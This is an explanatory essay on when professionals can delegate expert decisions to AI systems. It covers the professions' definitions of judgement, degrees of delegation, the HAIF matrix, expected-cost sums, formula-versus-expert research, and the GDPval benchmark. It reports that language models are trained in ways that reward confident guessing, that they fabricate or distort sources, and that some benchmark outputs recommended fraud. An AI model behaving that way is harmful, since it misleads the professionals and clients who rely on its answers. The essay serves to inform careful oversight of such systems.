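# Professional judgement and the limits of delegating expert decisions to AI systems

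## What professional judgement is and what it means to delegate it

Professional judgement is a qualified person's reasoned choice, under a profession's standards, where the rules and the facts do not settle the answer. Auditors exercise it when they decide whether a company's estimate of its bad debts is reasonable, and doctors when they decide whether a patient is well enough to go home. Auditors, doctors and lawyers now use large language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) for parts of this work. Delegation means letting an AI system do part or all of the work of making a decision, from drafting a document to deciding alone. What a person gives up by delegating depends on how much they delegate and on what the judgement involves, which the professions have described in their own accounts.

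### How the professions define it

The most exact definition of professional judgement comes from auditing. In IFAC's *International Standard on Auditing 200*, which sets out an auditor's overall objectives, it means applying "relevant training, knowledge and experience" to make informed decisions about what to do in a particular audit, within auditing, accounting and ethical standards. Auditors need it to settle materiality (how large an error must be before it could sway people who rely on the accounts), to decide how much testing to do, and to assess whether management's estimates are reasonable. The standard also ties judgement to a person, an auditor whose training and experience have helped to build the necessary competence. That wording excludes a machine's output however good it is, so the definition is not evidence about whether auditors or machines give better answers.

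Doctors put more weight on uncertainty. The Royal College of Physicians' *Doctors in society* (2005) says that "the need for judgement in the face of uncertainty" distinguishes medicine, and that doctors take responsibility for their judgements and the consequences. *Holding of risk in medicine must evolve through all stages* (Whitty, Dickson, MacEwen and colleagues, 2026) calls this "holding risk". The paper, whose contributors include the chief medical officers of all four UK nations, notes that doctors often have to make serious decisions without all the information and must be willing to revisit them. It also warns that the choice that looks most cautious, such as waiting for more information, is often not the best one for the patient.

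*EC 3-5*, an ethical consideration from an older American code of conduct for lawyers, describes the essence of a lawyer's professional judgement as a trained ability to apply "the general body and philosophy of law" to a client's particular problem. It reserves work that requires this judgement for lawyers, but court clerks and police officers may do other work that requires special knowledge of some area of law. A companion passage, *EC 3-2*, adds that competent judgement requires a disciplined approach to legal problems and a firm ethical commitment.

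The management scholar Henry Mintzberg, quoted in *Uncertainty in a world of regulation*, describes professionalism as "the exercise of discretion, on behalf of another, in a situation of uncertainty". Discretion complicates the testing of AI systems because, as MDDUS's *A matter of judgement* points out, equally well-qualified and well-motivated people can reach different judgements. An answer that departs from one expert's view is therefore not wrong for that reason alone.

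Professional judgement can be reviewed, although *Clinical judgement and the medical profession* records the view of some doctors that clinical judgement is an irrational black box, or an excuse for not having read the latest journals. For auditors, IFAC says a reviewer can assess a judgement by asking whether it applies the principles competently and fits the facts known up to the date of the auditor's report, which rules out hindsight. The auditor must also document significant judgements well enough for an experienced outsider to understand them, and may not use judgement to justify a decision that the evidence does not support. Anyone reviewing an AI system's answer can apply the same standards.

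### The parts of an expert decision

An expert decision has four parts: finding the facts, knowing the rule, applying the rule to the case, and choosing what to do and answering for it.

In an invented case, a woman of 81 has spent four days in hospital with pneumonia. She lives alone and wants to go home. Her doctor needs facts: her temperature, her oxygen level, whether she can manage the stairs, and whether anyone will look in on her. Some of these are in the record, and the doctor has to ask about the others. The rule is the hospital's discharge policy, which requires 24 hours of stability. Her oxygen level dipped once overnight and recovered within minutes, so the doctor has to decide whether that counts as stable. Even if it does, the doctor still has to choose between discharging her tonight and tomorrow, weighing the risk of a relapse at home against the risks of a longer stay, and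 has to answer for the choice if it goes badly.

The last part draws on more than technical rules. Doctors must consider how much risk the patient will accept and, as Whitty and colleagues observe, winter pressures that also affect other patients. For lawyers, the Nebraska Judicial Branch's professional conduct rule *§ 3-502.1. Advisor* requires independent judgement and candid advice, and permits them to refer to moral, economic, social and political factors as well as the law.

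The *Professional Judgement Guidance* (2022) from the FRC, the UK's audit regulator, describes a process in which the auditor frames the issue, gathers information, analyses it, then stands back and concludes, and may return to an earlier step at any point. Framing matters especially because it determines which facts and rules look relevant. In one of the FRC's examples, a property may have lost value. The partner in charge plans to ask whether the company should write it down, and then whether any error exceeds the materiality figure for the whole group. A colleague points out that a smaller error could still change the reported profit of one division that investors watch closely, so the partner could have done the calculations correctly and still reached the wrong conclusion.

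In *The apprenticeship gap*, written for the UK society of the CFA Institute, the investment professional Sylvia Solomon makes a distinction between prediction and judgement that cuts across these parts. We predict what usually follows, but we need judgement to decide whether this occasion is different and whether it would be right to act on the prediction. Suppose a model predicts that 8 in 100 patients like the woman with pneumonia will return to hospital within a month (the figure is invented). It takes judgement to decide whether she resembles those patients, given that she lives alone and had a bad moment at 3 am, and whether a risk of 8 in 100 is acceptable to someone who badly wants to go home.

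The line between what can and cannot be delegated is less firm when the question is whether this occasion is different. That is partly a question of fact, and a system with more of the relevant facts may get better at answering it. Whether acting would be right depends on whose interests count and which risks are tolerable, and Solomon argues that the available data cannot settle that. She also argues that a model may help pension trustees to identify their options but cannot carry their fiduciary responsibility, the legal duty to act in the members' interests. This argument about accountability would hold even if the model were never wrong.

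### Degrees of delegation

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue that delegating a decision involves assigning authority and responsibility as well as splitting it into tasks, and so raises the question of who is accountable for the outcome. The amount of authority handed over can vary a great deal, as the four examples below show using the same invented patient.

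| Degree | What the AI system does | What the doctor does |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts | Summarises four days of notes and writes a discharge letter | Decides whether she goes home, then corrects and signs the letter |
| Recommends | Reads the record and proposes discharge today, with tablets | Accepts or rejects the proposal before anything happens |
| Decides subject to review | Enters a discharge order that takes effect at 4 pm | Can cancel the order before 4 pm |
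| Decides alone | Enters the order and books the transport | Sees no individual case; the hospital watches monthly readmission figures |

Delegating a draft is usually safer than delegating a decision, but a draft can still influence the decision. If an AI system's summary of a patient leaves out an overnight dip in oxygen, the system has already shaped how the doctor will see the facts. A draft can also cause anchoring, the tendency to judge later information against whatever came first. The FRC warns auditors about this with the example of a manager who starts from last year's threshold of 75% and lowers it to 70% because the risk has risen, when a fresh look at the company might have led to a quite different figure.

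The important change when a system moves from recommending to deciding subject to review is what happens if the doctor does nothing. An unread recommendation has no effect, but a discharge order sends the patient home even if nobody reads it. "Subject to review" can also mean very different amounts of checking. Tomašev and colleagues treat autonomy and monitoring as separate dimensions, and monitoring can be continuous, periodic or triggered by an event. A doctor who examines every order and one who samples ten of them on a Friday are both reviewing. Solomon asks whether such arrangements really have a human in the loop or "merely one near the end of the process". She worries about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which turns review into confirmation.

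At the far end the system does the choosing, but the answering stays behind. This explains an apparent contradiction in how professional bodies write about delegation. The FRC holds that an auditor cannot delegate a judgement even to a human expert, who may only supply information for it. The law firm Wilson Elser, in *California State Bar Issues 2026 Ethics Guidance on AI Use*, reads California's new guidance as barring lawyers from delegating professional judgement to AI. "Cannot" in these texts is a rule about responsibility. Nothing physically prevents a firm from letting software decide, and a firm that does so leaves somebody answering for a choice that no person made. (Some decisions also carry a legal duty to sign or supervise.)

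The degree of delegation can vary within a job. A hospital might let a system book follow-up appointments on its own but only draft discharge decisions. The right degree for each decision depends on factors such as how serious an error would be and how easily someone could catch it.

### How answers go wrong

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token from the text so far, the software selects one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, then train it further to produce answers that people or automatic graders score highly. No step in this cycle checks whether a sentence is true. A search tool can supply real documents, but the model still writes its account of them token by token. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues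 (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that false statements arise through ordinary statistical pressure wherever a model cannot distinguish them from facts, and that the usual scoring methods perpetuate them. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, so guessing scores better than admitting ignorance. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so training on their preferences can reward sounding certain over being accurate. An answer's fluency therefore shows that the model has learned how good answers read, but is only very weak evidence that the answer is true.

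Solomon notes that a junior's muddled paragraph or missing calculation showed supervisors where the junior's understanding was weak, whereas an AI system's answer does not necessarily become more hesitant as it becomes less reliable. Supervisors who delegate work to an AI system therefore lose a clue they used to rely on.

A false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact is a hallucination. For someone reviewing expert work that word is too broad, and it also misses some failures altogether. Four kinds of error need separate names:

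- A fabrication is a hallucination that invents its object. In 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* recommended a novel called *Migrations* by Maggie O'Farrell, a real author who has written no such book, as Herman (2026), in *AI in accountancy*, recounts.
- A distortion is a claim about a real source or fact that misstates its content, meaning or weight, as when a legal research tool cites a real case and presents an argument that the court rejected as the court's ruling.
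- An omission is a missing fact, issue or caveat that would change the decision. The discharge summary without the overnight dip in oxygen is one.
- Unjustified confidence is more certainty than the evidence supports, as in "she is safe to go home" when nobody has measured her oxygen level since breakfast. The statement may even turn out to be true.

Fabrications are the easiest to detect, since a search for the book or case finds nothing and takes little expertise, but people don't always notice them. Herman also describes a claim against the London borough of Haringey in which the claimant's side relied five times on non-existent case law that a simple look-up would have exposed. The pupil barrister denied knowingly using AI but accepted that she might have relied on Google's AI summaries.

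Confirming that a cited case exists does not reveal whether the answer distorts it. The name and date are correct, and the words in question may well appear in the judgment, because the court set out the losing argument before rejecting it. To find the error, a reader has to open the source and understand it, and Wilson Elser observes that this often takes subtle analysis of the underlying material. A checker who confirms only that each reference is real may become more confident in the answer than before.

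An omission leaves no sentence to check, but the professions still treat it as a full error. IFAC counts omissions among misstatements, and they are material if they could reasonably be expected to influence the economic decisions of people who use the accounts. The 2023 version of the State Bar of California's *Generative AI Practical Guidance*, since replaced, made the related point that a lawyer's duty of competence requires more than finding and removing false results. In the invented discharge case, a doctor could check every line of the AI system's summary against the notes and find no mistakes. Only someone who opens the night chart, or who already knows to ask about the night, will find the dip.

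## Deciding which decisions to hand over

It is better to consider each recurring decision separately than to hand over or keep a whole job. Reviewing a set of contracts, for example, includes some work that a machine can do and anyone can check, and some that depends on what the client wants.

In a hypothetical case, a law firm acts for a client buying a group of shopping centres with 600 leases. The firm has to find the date, if any, on which each tenant may leave early (the break date). It also has to decide whether an oddly worded clause in some of the leases gives the tenant that right, and advise the client whether to go ahead at the agreed price. One team does all of this for one fee, but it has good reason to treat the three decisions differently.

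### Seven questions to ask

A decision is structured if someone could write down in advance what goes into it, which rules apply and what a finished answer looks like. Finding the break date in a lease is structured, but advising on the price isn't, because a good adviser may realise halfway through that the leases matter less than the largest tenant's finances.

Verifiability is how easily and reliably someone can tell whether an output is right. Tomašev and colleagues point out that when verifiability is high, people can delegate with little trust or even automate the check, but when it is low, they need a trusted delegate or intensive oversight. Verifiability can differ between two answers to the same question. If an AI system reports a break date in clause 14 of a lease, a lawyer can check that clause, but has to read the whole lease to be sure of a report that there is no break date.

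Assessing the harm from an error means considering who would bear it and how bad it could get, as well as the average. Missing a break date in a lease might cost the client a year's rent on one shop, while bad advice on the price could cost millions.

Whether a decision can be reversed is a separate question. Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email, which anyone can undo, with sending it, making a trade or deleting a database, and they want stricter limits on authority for the irreversible actions. In the lease case, a lawyer who notices a missed break date can correct the report with a phone call, but only until the client signs. Someone has to notice the error first, so one that nobody is looking for is irreversible in practice.

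It can take days to find out whether a decision was right, and sometimes nobody ever does. Without known outcomes, nobody can count the errors made by the AI system or the lawyer. For example, a client who buys the shopping centres will never find out what would have happened otherwise. When outcomes give no feedback, a firm can sometimes create it by asking a second lawyer to read a sample of leases without seeing the first set of answers.

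Some decisions also depend on the client's values. Two clients with the same 600 leases could rightly make opposite choices because one has borrowed heavily and the other can afford a few empty shops. Where success depends largely on preference, Tomašev and colleagues expect a human to specify the values and respond to successive attempts. Many people seem to want that role. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults with experience of AI about 45 tasks, from finding recipes to support in emotional distress. Respondents were more willing to delegate travel and communication than health or professional work, and in their written comments they often welcomed an AI agent that did much of a task but left them oversight or the final say. These are preferences about everyday tasks, so they help predict what clients will accept but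 are not evidence that an agent would do the work safely.

The last question is how well the system has performed on this exact task. A high score on a law exam is weak evidence that it will get break dates right in old retail leases. Human experts' skill also varies from task to task, which the psychologists Kahneman and Klein (2009) call "fractionated expertise" in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. One of their examples is auditors who are skilled with hard data such as accounts receivable (money that customers owe) but may do much less well with signs of fraud.

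For the invented law firm, the answers might look like this:

| Question | Find the break date | Interpret the odd clause | Advise on the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| How structured is it? | Highly | Partly | Barely |
| How cheaply can someone check it? | A minute if the system gives a date, an hour if it finds none | An hour of a property lawyer's time | Only by doing the work again |
| What does an error cost? | Perhaps a year's rent on one shop | The same, on every lease with that clause | Possibly millions |
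| Can the firm reverse it? | Until the client signs | Until the client signs | Until the client signs |
| Do outcomes feed back? | Yes, if a second lawyer reads a sample | Only if a tenant tries to leave | Hardly ever |
| Whose values does it turn on? | Nobody's | Nobody's, though the law may be unclear | The client's |
| What has the system shown on this task? | Nothing yet | Nothing yet | Nothing yet |

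The firm can then sort each decision in five steps:

1. Find out whether a law or professional rule requires a qualified person to make the decision.
2. If it turns on somebody's values, leave the choice with that person and consider delegating only the work that leads up to it.
3. If nobody can check the output at a sensible cost and outcomes never come back, let the system draft but nothing more.
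4. For everything else, let the cost of an error and the chance of reversing it determine how much review happens before the output takes effect.
5. Start at the lowest useful degree of delegation, and raise it only on a record of this task.

This order is a reasoned default, and nobody has tested it against the alternatives.

### The HAIF matrix

Some teams will want a fixed table to sort by, and Bara (2026), in *HAIF*, offers one. HAIF stands for Human–AI Integration Framework, a set of working rules for teams that share their work with AI systems. Bara rates each task on how structured it is, how feasible it is to verify the output, what an error would cost, and what quality the AI system has shown on that type of task. The ratings lead to one of four tiers, or to a ban on AI for the task:

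| Structure | Verifiability | Record on this task | Low cost of error | Medium cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Mature | Tier 4 | Tier 3 | Tier 2 |
| High | High | Established | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 2 |
| High | Medium | Established | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Medium | Medium | Established | Tier 2 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Medium | Medium | Emerging | Tier 2 | Tier 1 | No AI |
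| Low on either | Low on either | Any | Tier 1 | Tier 1 | No AI |
| Any | Any | Unproven | Tier 1 (pilot) | Tier 1 (pilot) | No AI |

At tier 1 a person does the work with some help from the system. At tier 2 the system produces the output and a person reviews all of it before it goes out. At tier 3 the output goes out and people check a sample afterwards. Bara suggests a 20% sample for a team with no earlier data. At tier 4 the system works alone within set limits, and people audit it from time to time. A named person answers for the output at every tier.

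The most important rule is that a system's rating can rise only on evidence from lower tiers, so a system that has never done a task starts as unproven, however capable it is elsewhere. Bara recommends at least three working cycles before a move from tier 1 to tier 2, five more before tier 3 and eight more before tier 4, with an error rate below the team's threshold and no critical errors. For a team that works in two-week cycles, moving from tier 1 to tier 4 takes at least 32 weeks. A single critical error is enough to demote a task, and any member of the team can do so without asking permission. Bara makes demotion easier than promotion because he expects teams under pressure to delegate too much too soon.

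In the lease case, finding break dates would start as a tier 1 pilot and could move to tier 2 once the system had an established record. Misinterpreting the unusual clause would be a serious error because it would affect every lease that contains the clause. Interpreting it would therefore be off limits at first and would move only to tier 1 once the system had an established record. The advice on price would stay off limits.

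HAIF is a proposal that, Bara says, has not been tested in the field and uses thresholds that are informed estimates. There seem to be no published tests of it either. He demonstrates it only on an invented software team. In that example, two tasks, a documentation update and a script for moving live data, seem to get more AI involvement than the nearest rows of the matrix would allow, so using the matrix is evidently less mechanical than it looks.

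The matrix also has a gap where most professionals will start. It bans AI from a task if an error would be costly and the system is unproven, so the system can never build a record on that task. A firm can get round this by running the system on closed files, where the answers are already known and an error harms nobody, or on low-stakes examples of the same task. The matrix also does not rate reversibility or values separately, although Bara's description of a low-cost error includes "correctable" and his description of low verifiability includes "subjective".

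### The expected-cost test

The matrix doesn't define the boundary between medium and high cost. A firm that can estimate error rates can set it by comparing the cost per case of each arrangement, including the cost of undetected errors. Tomašev and colleagues note more generally that rigorous monitoring makes delegating to AI more expensive, so a human may be cheaper where the consequences are serious.

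Let p_A be the share of cases that the AI system gets wrong, p_H the share that a human expert gets wrong, L the loss from one error, and d the share of the AI system's errors that a reviewer catches. The expected cost per case is then:

- AI alone: p_A × L, plus the running cost
- AI with review: p_A × (1 − d) × L, plus the running cost and the cost of review
- Human: p_H × L, plus the fee

In an invented example, an AI system is wrong in 4% of cases and a human in 3%. A reviewer catches 20% of the system's errors. The system costs $1 a case, the review $15 and the human $60.

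| Loss per error | AI alone | AI with review, d = 20% | Human | AI with review, d = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $41 | $48 | $90 | $32 |
| $10,000 | $401 | $336 | $360 | $176 |
| $50,000 | $2,001 | $1,616 | $1,560 | $816 |

If the reviewer catches 20% of the AI's errors (d = 20%), review lowers the error rate from 4% to 3.2% and costs $15 per case. Review is worth paying for when the loss from an error, L, is more than $1,875 (0.008 × L > $15). Below that, AI alone is cheapest. A human deciding alone is wrong 3% of the time and costs $44 more per case than the reviewed system. Over 1,000 cases, the firm would pay an extra $44,000 to avoid two errors, so the human is worth it only if each error costs more than $22,000.

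If the reviewer catches 60% of errors, the reviewed system is wrong 1.6% of the time. That makes it both cheaper and more accurate than the human, so the upper limit disappears. Review also becomes worth its cost at a smaller loss, $625. The upper limit disappears once d, the share of errors the reviewer catches, reaches 25%, because 4% × 0.75 equals the human's 3%. If d is below about 6%, review is never the cheapest option. AI alone is cheapest up to a loss of $5,900, and the human is cheapest above that. Few firms measure d, and automation bias tends to keep it low.

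The test assumes that the firm knows the error rates. Eight errors in 200 trial cases give an estimate of 4%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to nearly 8%. If it is 5% and nothing else changes, the human becomes the cheapest choice above $4,400 instead of $22,000. If it is 3%, the human is never the cheapest choice. A firm that has run only a small trial should repeat the calculation across the whole plausible range and trust the answer only if it stays the same.

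The comparison also assumes that every error costs the same. A single average works only if the human and the system make the same mix of cheap and expensive mistakes. Suppose that a typical human error costs $10,000, but the system, which misses what is unusual, makes errors that cost $15,000 on average. The human then costs $360 per case and the reviewed system $496, although the table above shows the reviewed system as cheaper when every error costs $10,000.

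The sums also rest on smaller assumptions that are easy to miss, including that correction is free and that the reviewer never changes a right answer to a wrong one. They leave out who bears the loss, so a firm could use them to justify saving its own fees at its client's expense. They also leave out how errors cluster. A 4% error rate on 600 leases means 24 errors, which might be scattered or all come from one standard form that the system misreads. The error rate is the same either way, but the client may be much less able to bear the clustered errors.

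### Formulas against experts

The expected-cost test counts the errors made by a person and by a machine, and social scientists have compared experts with formulas this way since the 1920s. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes the earliest such study that the psychologist Paul Meehl found. The sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 facts about men who came up for parole in Illinois, such as their age, their offence and whether they had ever held a job. He scored each fact 0 or 1 and added up the scores. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five points.

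Burgess then compared his sum with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists on 1,000 men. The first psychiatrist was right for 85% of the men expected to keep to their parole and 30% of those expected to break it. The second was right for 80% and 51%, and the sum for 86% and 51%. The sum also gave a prediction for every man, whereas the psychiatrists marked some as uncertain.

Meehl gathered about 20 such comparisons in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), and the formulas did better in almost every one. "Clinical" means an expert weighs the information in their head, and "statistical" means a formula does it. Robyn Dawes later defended very crude formulas in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*. A model is "improper" if nobody has worked out the best weights from data, as in Burgess's simple sum.

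In the largest count of how formulas compare with experts, William Grove and his colleagues pooled 136 studies in 2000, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology. Kahneman and Klein report that formulas did better in 63 of them, experts did better in 8, and the two performed about equally in 65. A second review, which Recht also cites, covered 48 predictions and found formulas better in 52%, experts better in 10% and neither better in 38%. Ties still matter when deciding what to delegate, because the formula usually costs less.

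Much of the formulas' advantage comes from consistency. Kahneman and Klein describe an experiment in which Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients as psychotic or neurotic from personality tests, then built a statistical model of how each clinician weighed the scores. On new cases, the models almost always beat the clinicians they copied. Each model used only the clinician's own weighting, but applied it the same way every time.

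Meehl's claim applies only under certain conditions, which much professional work does not meet. As Recht explains, the question must have a short list of possible answers, the information must be machine-readable, and the expert and the formula must have the same information. Meehl thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions.

Recht adds that judging by averages decides the comparison in the formula's favour in advance. If a formula and an expert see identical data on a group of people, the best forecast for all of them is the rate at which the outcome occurs in the group. Suppose 100 tenants look the same on paper and 30 will leave early. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, is the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the tenant leaves, 0 if not), so lower is better. A forecast of 30% for everyone scores 0.21. An expert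 who picks out 30 tenants on a hunch unrelated to who will leave will name about 9 of the leavers and score 0.42.

An expert can beat the formula only by noticing something missing from the data. Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken a leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will predict better than the formula that week. Meehl accepted this but argued that we can count how often an expert's exceptions turn out to be right, and should ignore experts whose exceptions do worse than the formula. Recht's answer is that the person in front of the doctor or judge cares about one case, and that professionals often weigh benefits that the score leaves out.

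Kahneman had spent his career studying the errors of intuition, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options. They agreed that expert intuition deserves trust when two conditions hold. The situation must contain reliable cues, and the expert must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal units met both conditions, and some could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, although at first they could not say how. People who pick individual shares or forecast distant political events have too few reliable cues to learn from. In either setting, an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the judgement is right.

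Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues and did not wash his hands in between, so he spread the disease and made his own predictions come true.

They think formulas clearly outperform people in two situations: when the cues are so weak that only consistent use of them beats chance, and when the cues are so strong that people fail only through lapses of attention. Their example of the first is lending to individuals, where they judge that algorithms have made decisions fairer, faster and cheaper. To use a formula, though, a firm needs the right variables, a reliable measure of success, many similar past cases, enough benefit to cover the cost, and conditions that will not soon change. On the last requirement,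 Recht warns that medical risk scores can stay in use for decades although they lose their accuracy within years.

None of the studies in these reviews tested a language model, so their results may not apply to one. Burgess's sum gives the same man the same score every time, whereas a language model may answer the same case differently on different runs. Its answers also may not have been fitted to records of how similar cases turned out. The research still makes it hard to assume that an expert must be better, and it shows how to compare the two, by counting the errors each makes on the same cases.

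### Whether judgement needs a stake in the world

Some critics think that error counts don't capture what judgement is. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum distinguished calculation from judgement and argued that we ought not to give computers certain tasks even if they could do them. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith similarly distinguished "reckoning" from judgement in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). On this view, a person who judges is committed to getting the world right and has something to lose by getting it wrong, while a program that processes symbols about a patient has no such stake, however good its output.

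Meehl's side can reply that if having a stake improves judgement, the improvement should appear in the results. Goldberg's clinicians presumably cared about their patients, but they did worse than formulas, which have no stake in the outcome. The critics can answer that these comparisons are only possible once somebody has decided what counts as success. Burgess could score his formula because breaking parole had already been chosen as the outcome to predict. A parole board also has to decide how many men it is willing to keep in prison needlessly to prevent one crime, and it can't find the answer in records of past cases.

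Both replies are sound because they concern different parts of a decision. Where people agree on the outcome they want and can observe it, an expert who makes more errors than the AI system cannot justify keeping the work by caring more. When a decision also involves choosing which outcome to want, nobody can count errors until someone has made that choice, and the people who will live with the result have a reason to want whoever makes it to be answerable to them. Weizenbaum's claim that we ought not to delegate some things at all is a moral one, so error rates cannot refute it. Following it means accepting whatever extra harm the less accurate decision-maker does, and people who make the claim should be willing to state how much harm that is.

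### Delegating to an agent with different values

People often delegate to human experts who have a stake in the decision but whose interests differ from their own, such as financial advisers who would like a higher fee. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, work out when such delegation is rational. They argue that it depends on how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match those of the person delegating, and what they call its reach, meaning the options and problems open to it.

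In one example, Alice can open a box that holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it shut and get nothing. If she decides for herself, she should always open it, for an average of 2. She could instead let Bob decide. He has better information because he first looks into another box and learns one amount that hers does not contain. But his values differ from hers. Opening the box is worth either 4 more to him than to Alice or 3 less, with equal probability, so he is sometimes too willing to open it and sometimes too reluctant. Across the 12 equally likely cases, Alice would average about 1.92 with Bob in charge, so she should decide for herself. If Bob shared her values, his extra information would raise her average to 2.33, but the mismatch lowers it by slightly more than the information adds.

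Training that rewards guessing can put a language model in Bob's position even if the model has no hidden motives, because a client may much prefer no answer to a wrong one.

Herrmann and colleagues show that the conditions for handing over every possible decision are very strict. Even if the agent shares her values, the person delegating must trust its beliefs totally, which means that whenever she learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least a certain amount, she must come to expect at least that amount too. If their values may differ, she must also come to share the agent's preferences once she learns what it believes and wants. Hardly any adviser, human or artificial, would meet these conditions. To be given just one type of decision, the agent only has to do better on average than she would, by her standards, and its accuracy or reach can make up for imperfect values.

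An agent's wider reach can help even when its judgement is no better. In another example, Alice and Bob think alike and want the same things, but Bob has access to two additional boxes that contain only gains. Alice's average payoff is 0.67 a box and Bob's is 1.9. An AI system that reads all 600 leases, where a human team would have sampled 60, has this kind of advantage. Wider reach can also make things worse, as it would if the same system could email the tenants. The proofs assume that both parties maximise expected utility perfectly, which the paper acknowledges is rarely true of people or AI systems. It argues that delegation is even harder with real systems, whose aims are harder to see.

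Governments have long delegated decisions to bodies that know more than they do and may have different aims. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws lessons from American administrative law, which controls how government agencies use their powers. Caputo calls the analysis preliminary, and because it concerns using AI to govern AI, it applies to professional work only by analogy.

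When the US Congress delegates power to an agency, it must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and it must be explicit if it is delegating a question of major importance. In 2024 the Supreme Court also stopped judges from deferring to agencies' readings of the laws that empower them. A law firm using an AI system to review leases could set similar limits. It could tell the system in writing which leases to read, what to look for and when to stop and ask. It could also list the questions it will not delegate, and have a lawyer, not the system, decide whether an unusual lease falls within the instructions.

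Other lessons concern people who cannot judge the substance of a decision themselves. Courts often lack the expertise to say whether an agency made the right decision, but they can check that it considered the whole record and gave its reasons. People affected by a new rule get notice of it and a chance to comment, and they often know things the agency does not. In the lease case, the shopping centre managers may know that a tenant has already asked to leave. Caputo also warns that an overseer who second-guesses every technical choice loses the benefit of delegating.

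The duty to give reasons is the hardest of these to transfer. An agency must give its true reasons and may not invent respectable ones afterwards, but a language model's explanation is more generated text and might not describe how the model reached its answer. Caputo hopes that studying models' inner workings, and monitoring the reasoning they write out as they work, will eventually reveal more about their decisions than courts can learn about an official's. For now, the law firm would do better to ask for evidence a lawyer can check, such as the clause number and exact wording behind each break date, and a list of every lease the system failed to read.

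## How well current systems do expert work

A firm new to an AI system has no record of its own to judge it by, so it usually starts from published tests, whose headline figures can be hard to reconcile. In 2026 the best model equalled or beat human experts on about three-quarters of one set of professional tasks, while the leading model on another set completed about a quarter. Much of that gap comes from how the testers defined success. A score therefore means little until the firm knows what the graders were looking for, who they were, and how bad the failures were.

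### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on work from 44 occupations, including law, auditing, nursing and financial analysis. The researchers work at OpenAI, so some of the models they tested were their employer's. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a request, often with files attached, and an expert's finished work, which would take an expert about seven hours on average to produce.

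For the published results, experts in the same occupation graded work on 220 of the tasks. They read the request and the files, then ranked the human's work and the models' work without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. In September 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons. In the version of *GDPval* for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, the top model did so in roughly 74%.

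That appears to be the newest figure from expert graders. The *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, is more recent and ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first with an Elo rating of 1866. Elo ratings, which come from chess, rank competitors by their results against one another. Opus 5.5's rating means that it tends to beat other models, but doesn't measure how often an expert would prefer its work to a person's.

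A win in GDPval means that a grader preferred the model's work, not necessarily that the work was correct. Two experts who graded the same comparison agreed only 71% of the time. Graders considered appearance as well as substance. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5, which ranked lower overall, did especially well on calculations and following instructions. An audit firm that chose by overall rank might have picked the wrong model.

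The win rate also doesn't show how bad the losses were. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate a sample of the work in which GPT-5 had lost to the human. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. In 23% of the ratings, the new expert disagreed with the first grader and thought the model's work was better. In the remaining half or so, the model's work was rated usable but weaker than the human's.

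GPT-5 beat the expert in 39% of comparisons, so it lost at most 61%. If the sample was typical, up to 18% of all its work was unfit for use and up to 2% was dangerous. The experts did not rate the human work this way, so these figures cannot be compared with a human rate. The 74% figure also does not show whether dangerous errors have become rarer in newer models.

Checking also uses up most of the time that a model saves. GPT-5 produced its work about 90 times faster than an expert, who needed 404 minutes on average for the 220 tasks. But an expert took 109 minutes to review a piece of work, and would have to redo the 61% that did not beat the human version:

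109 + 4.5 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

The 4.5 minutes cover only the model's time, and the whole process is only 1.12 times as fast as an expert working alone. If 74% of the work were good enough and review time stayed the same, the total would fall to about 220 minutes. Both calculations assume that the reviewer spots all inadequate work, and they leave out catastrophic mistakes, which the paper acknowledges can be disproportionately expensive in some fields.

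### The Legal Agent Benchmark

Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms, scores work against a fixed standard rather than against a human's work. *Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes 1,250 tasks in 24 areas of law. Each task has a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring an answer. The rubrics contain over 75,000 criteria in all, or about 60 per task.

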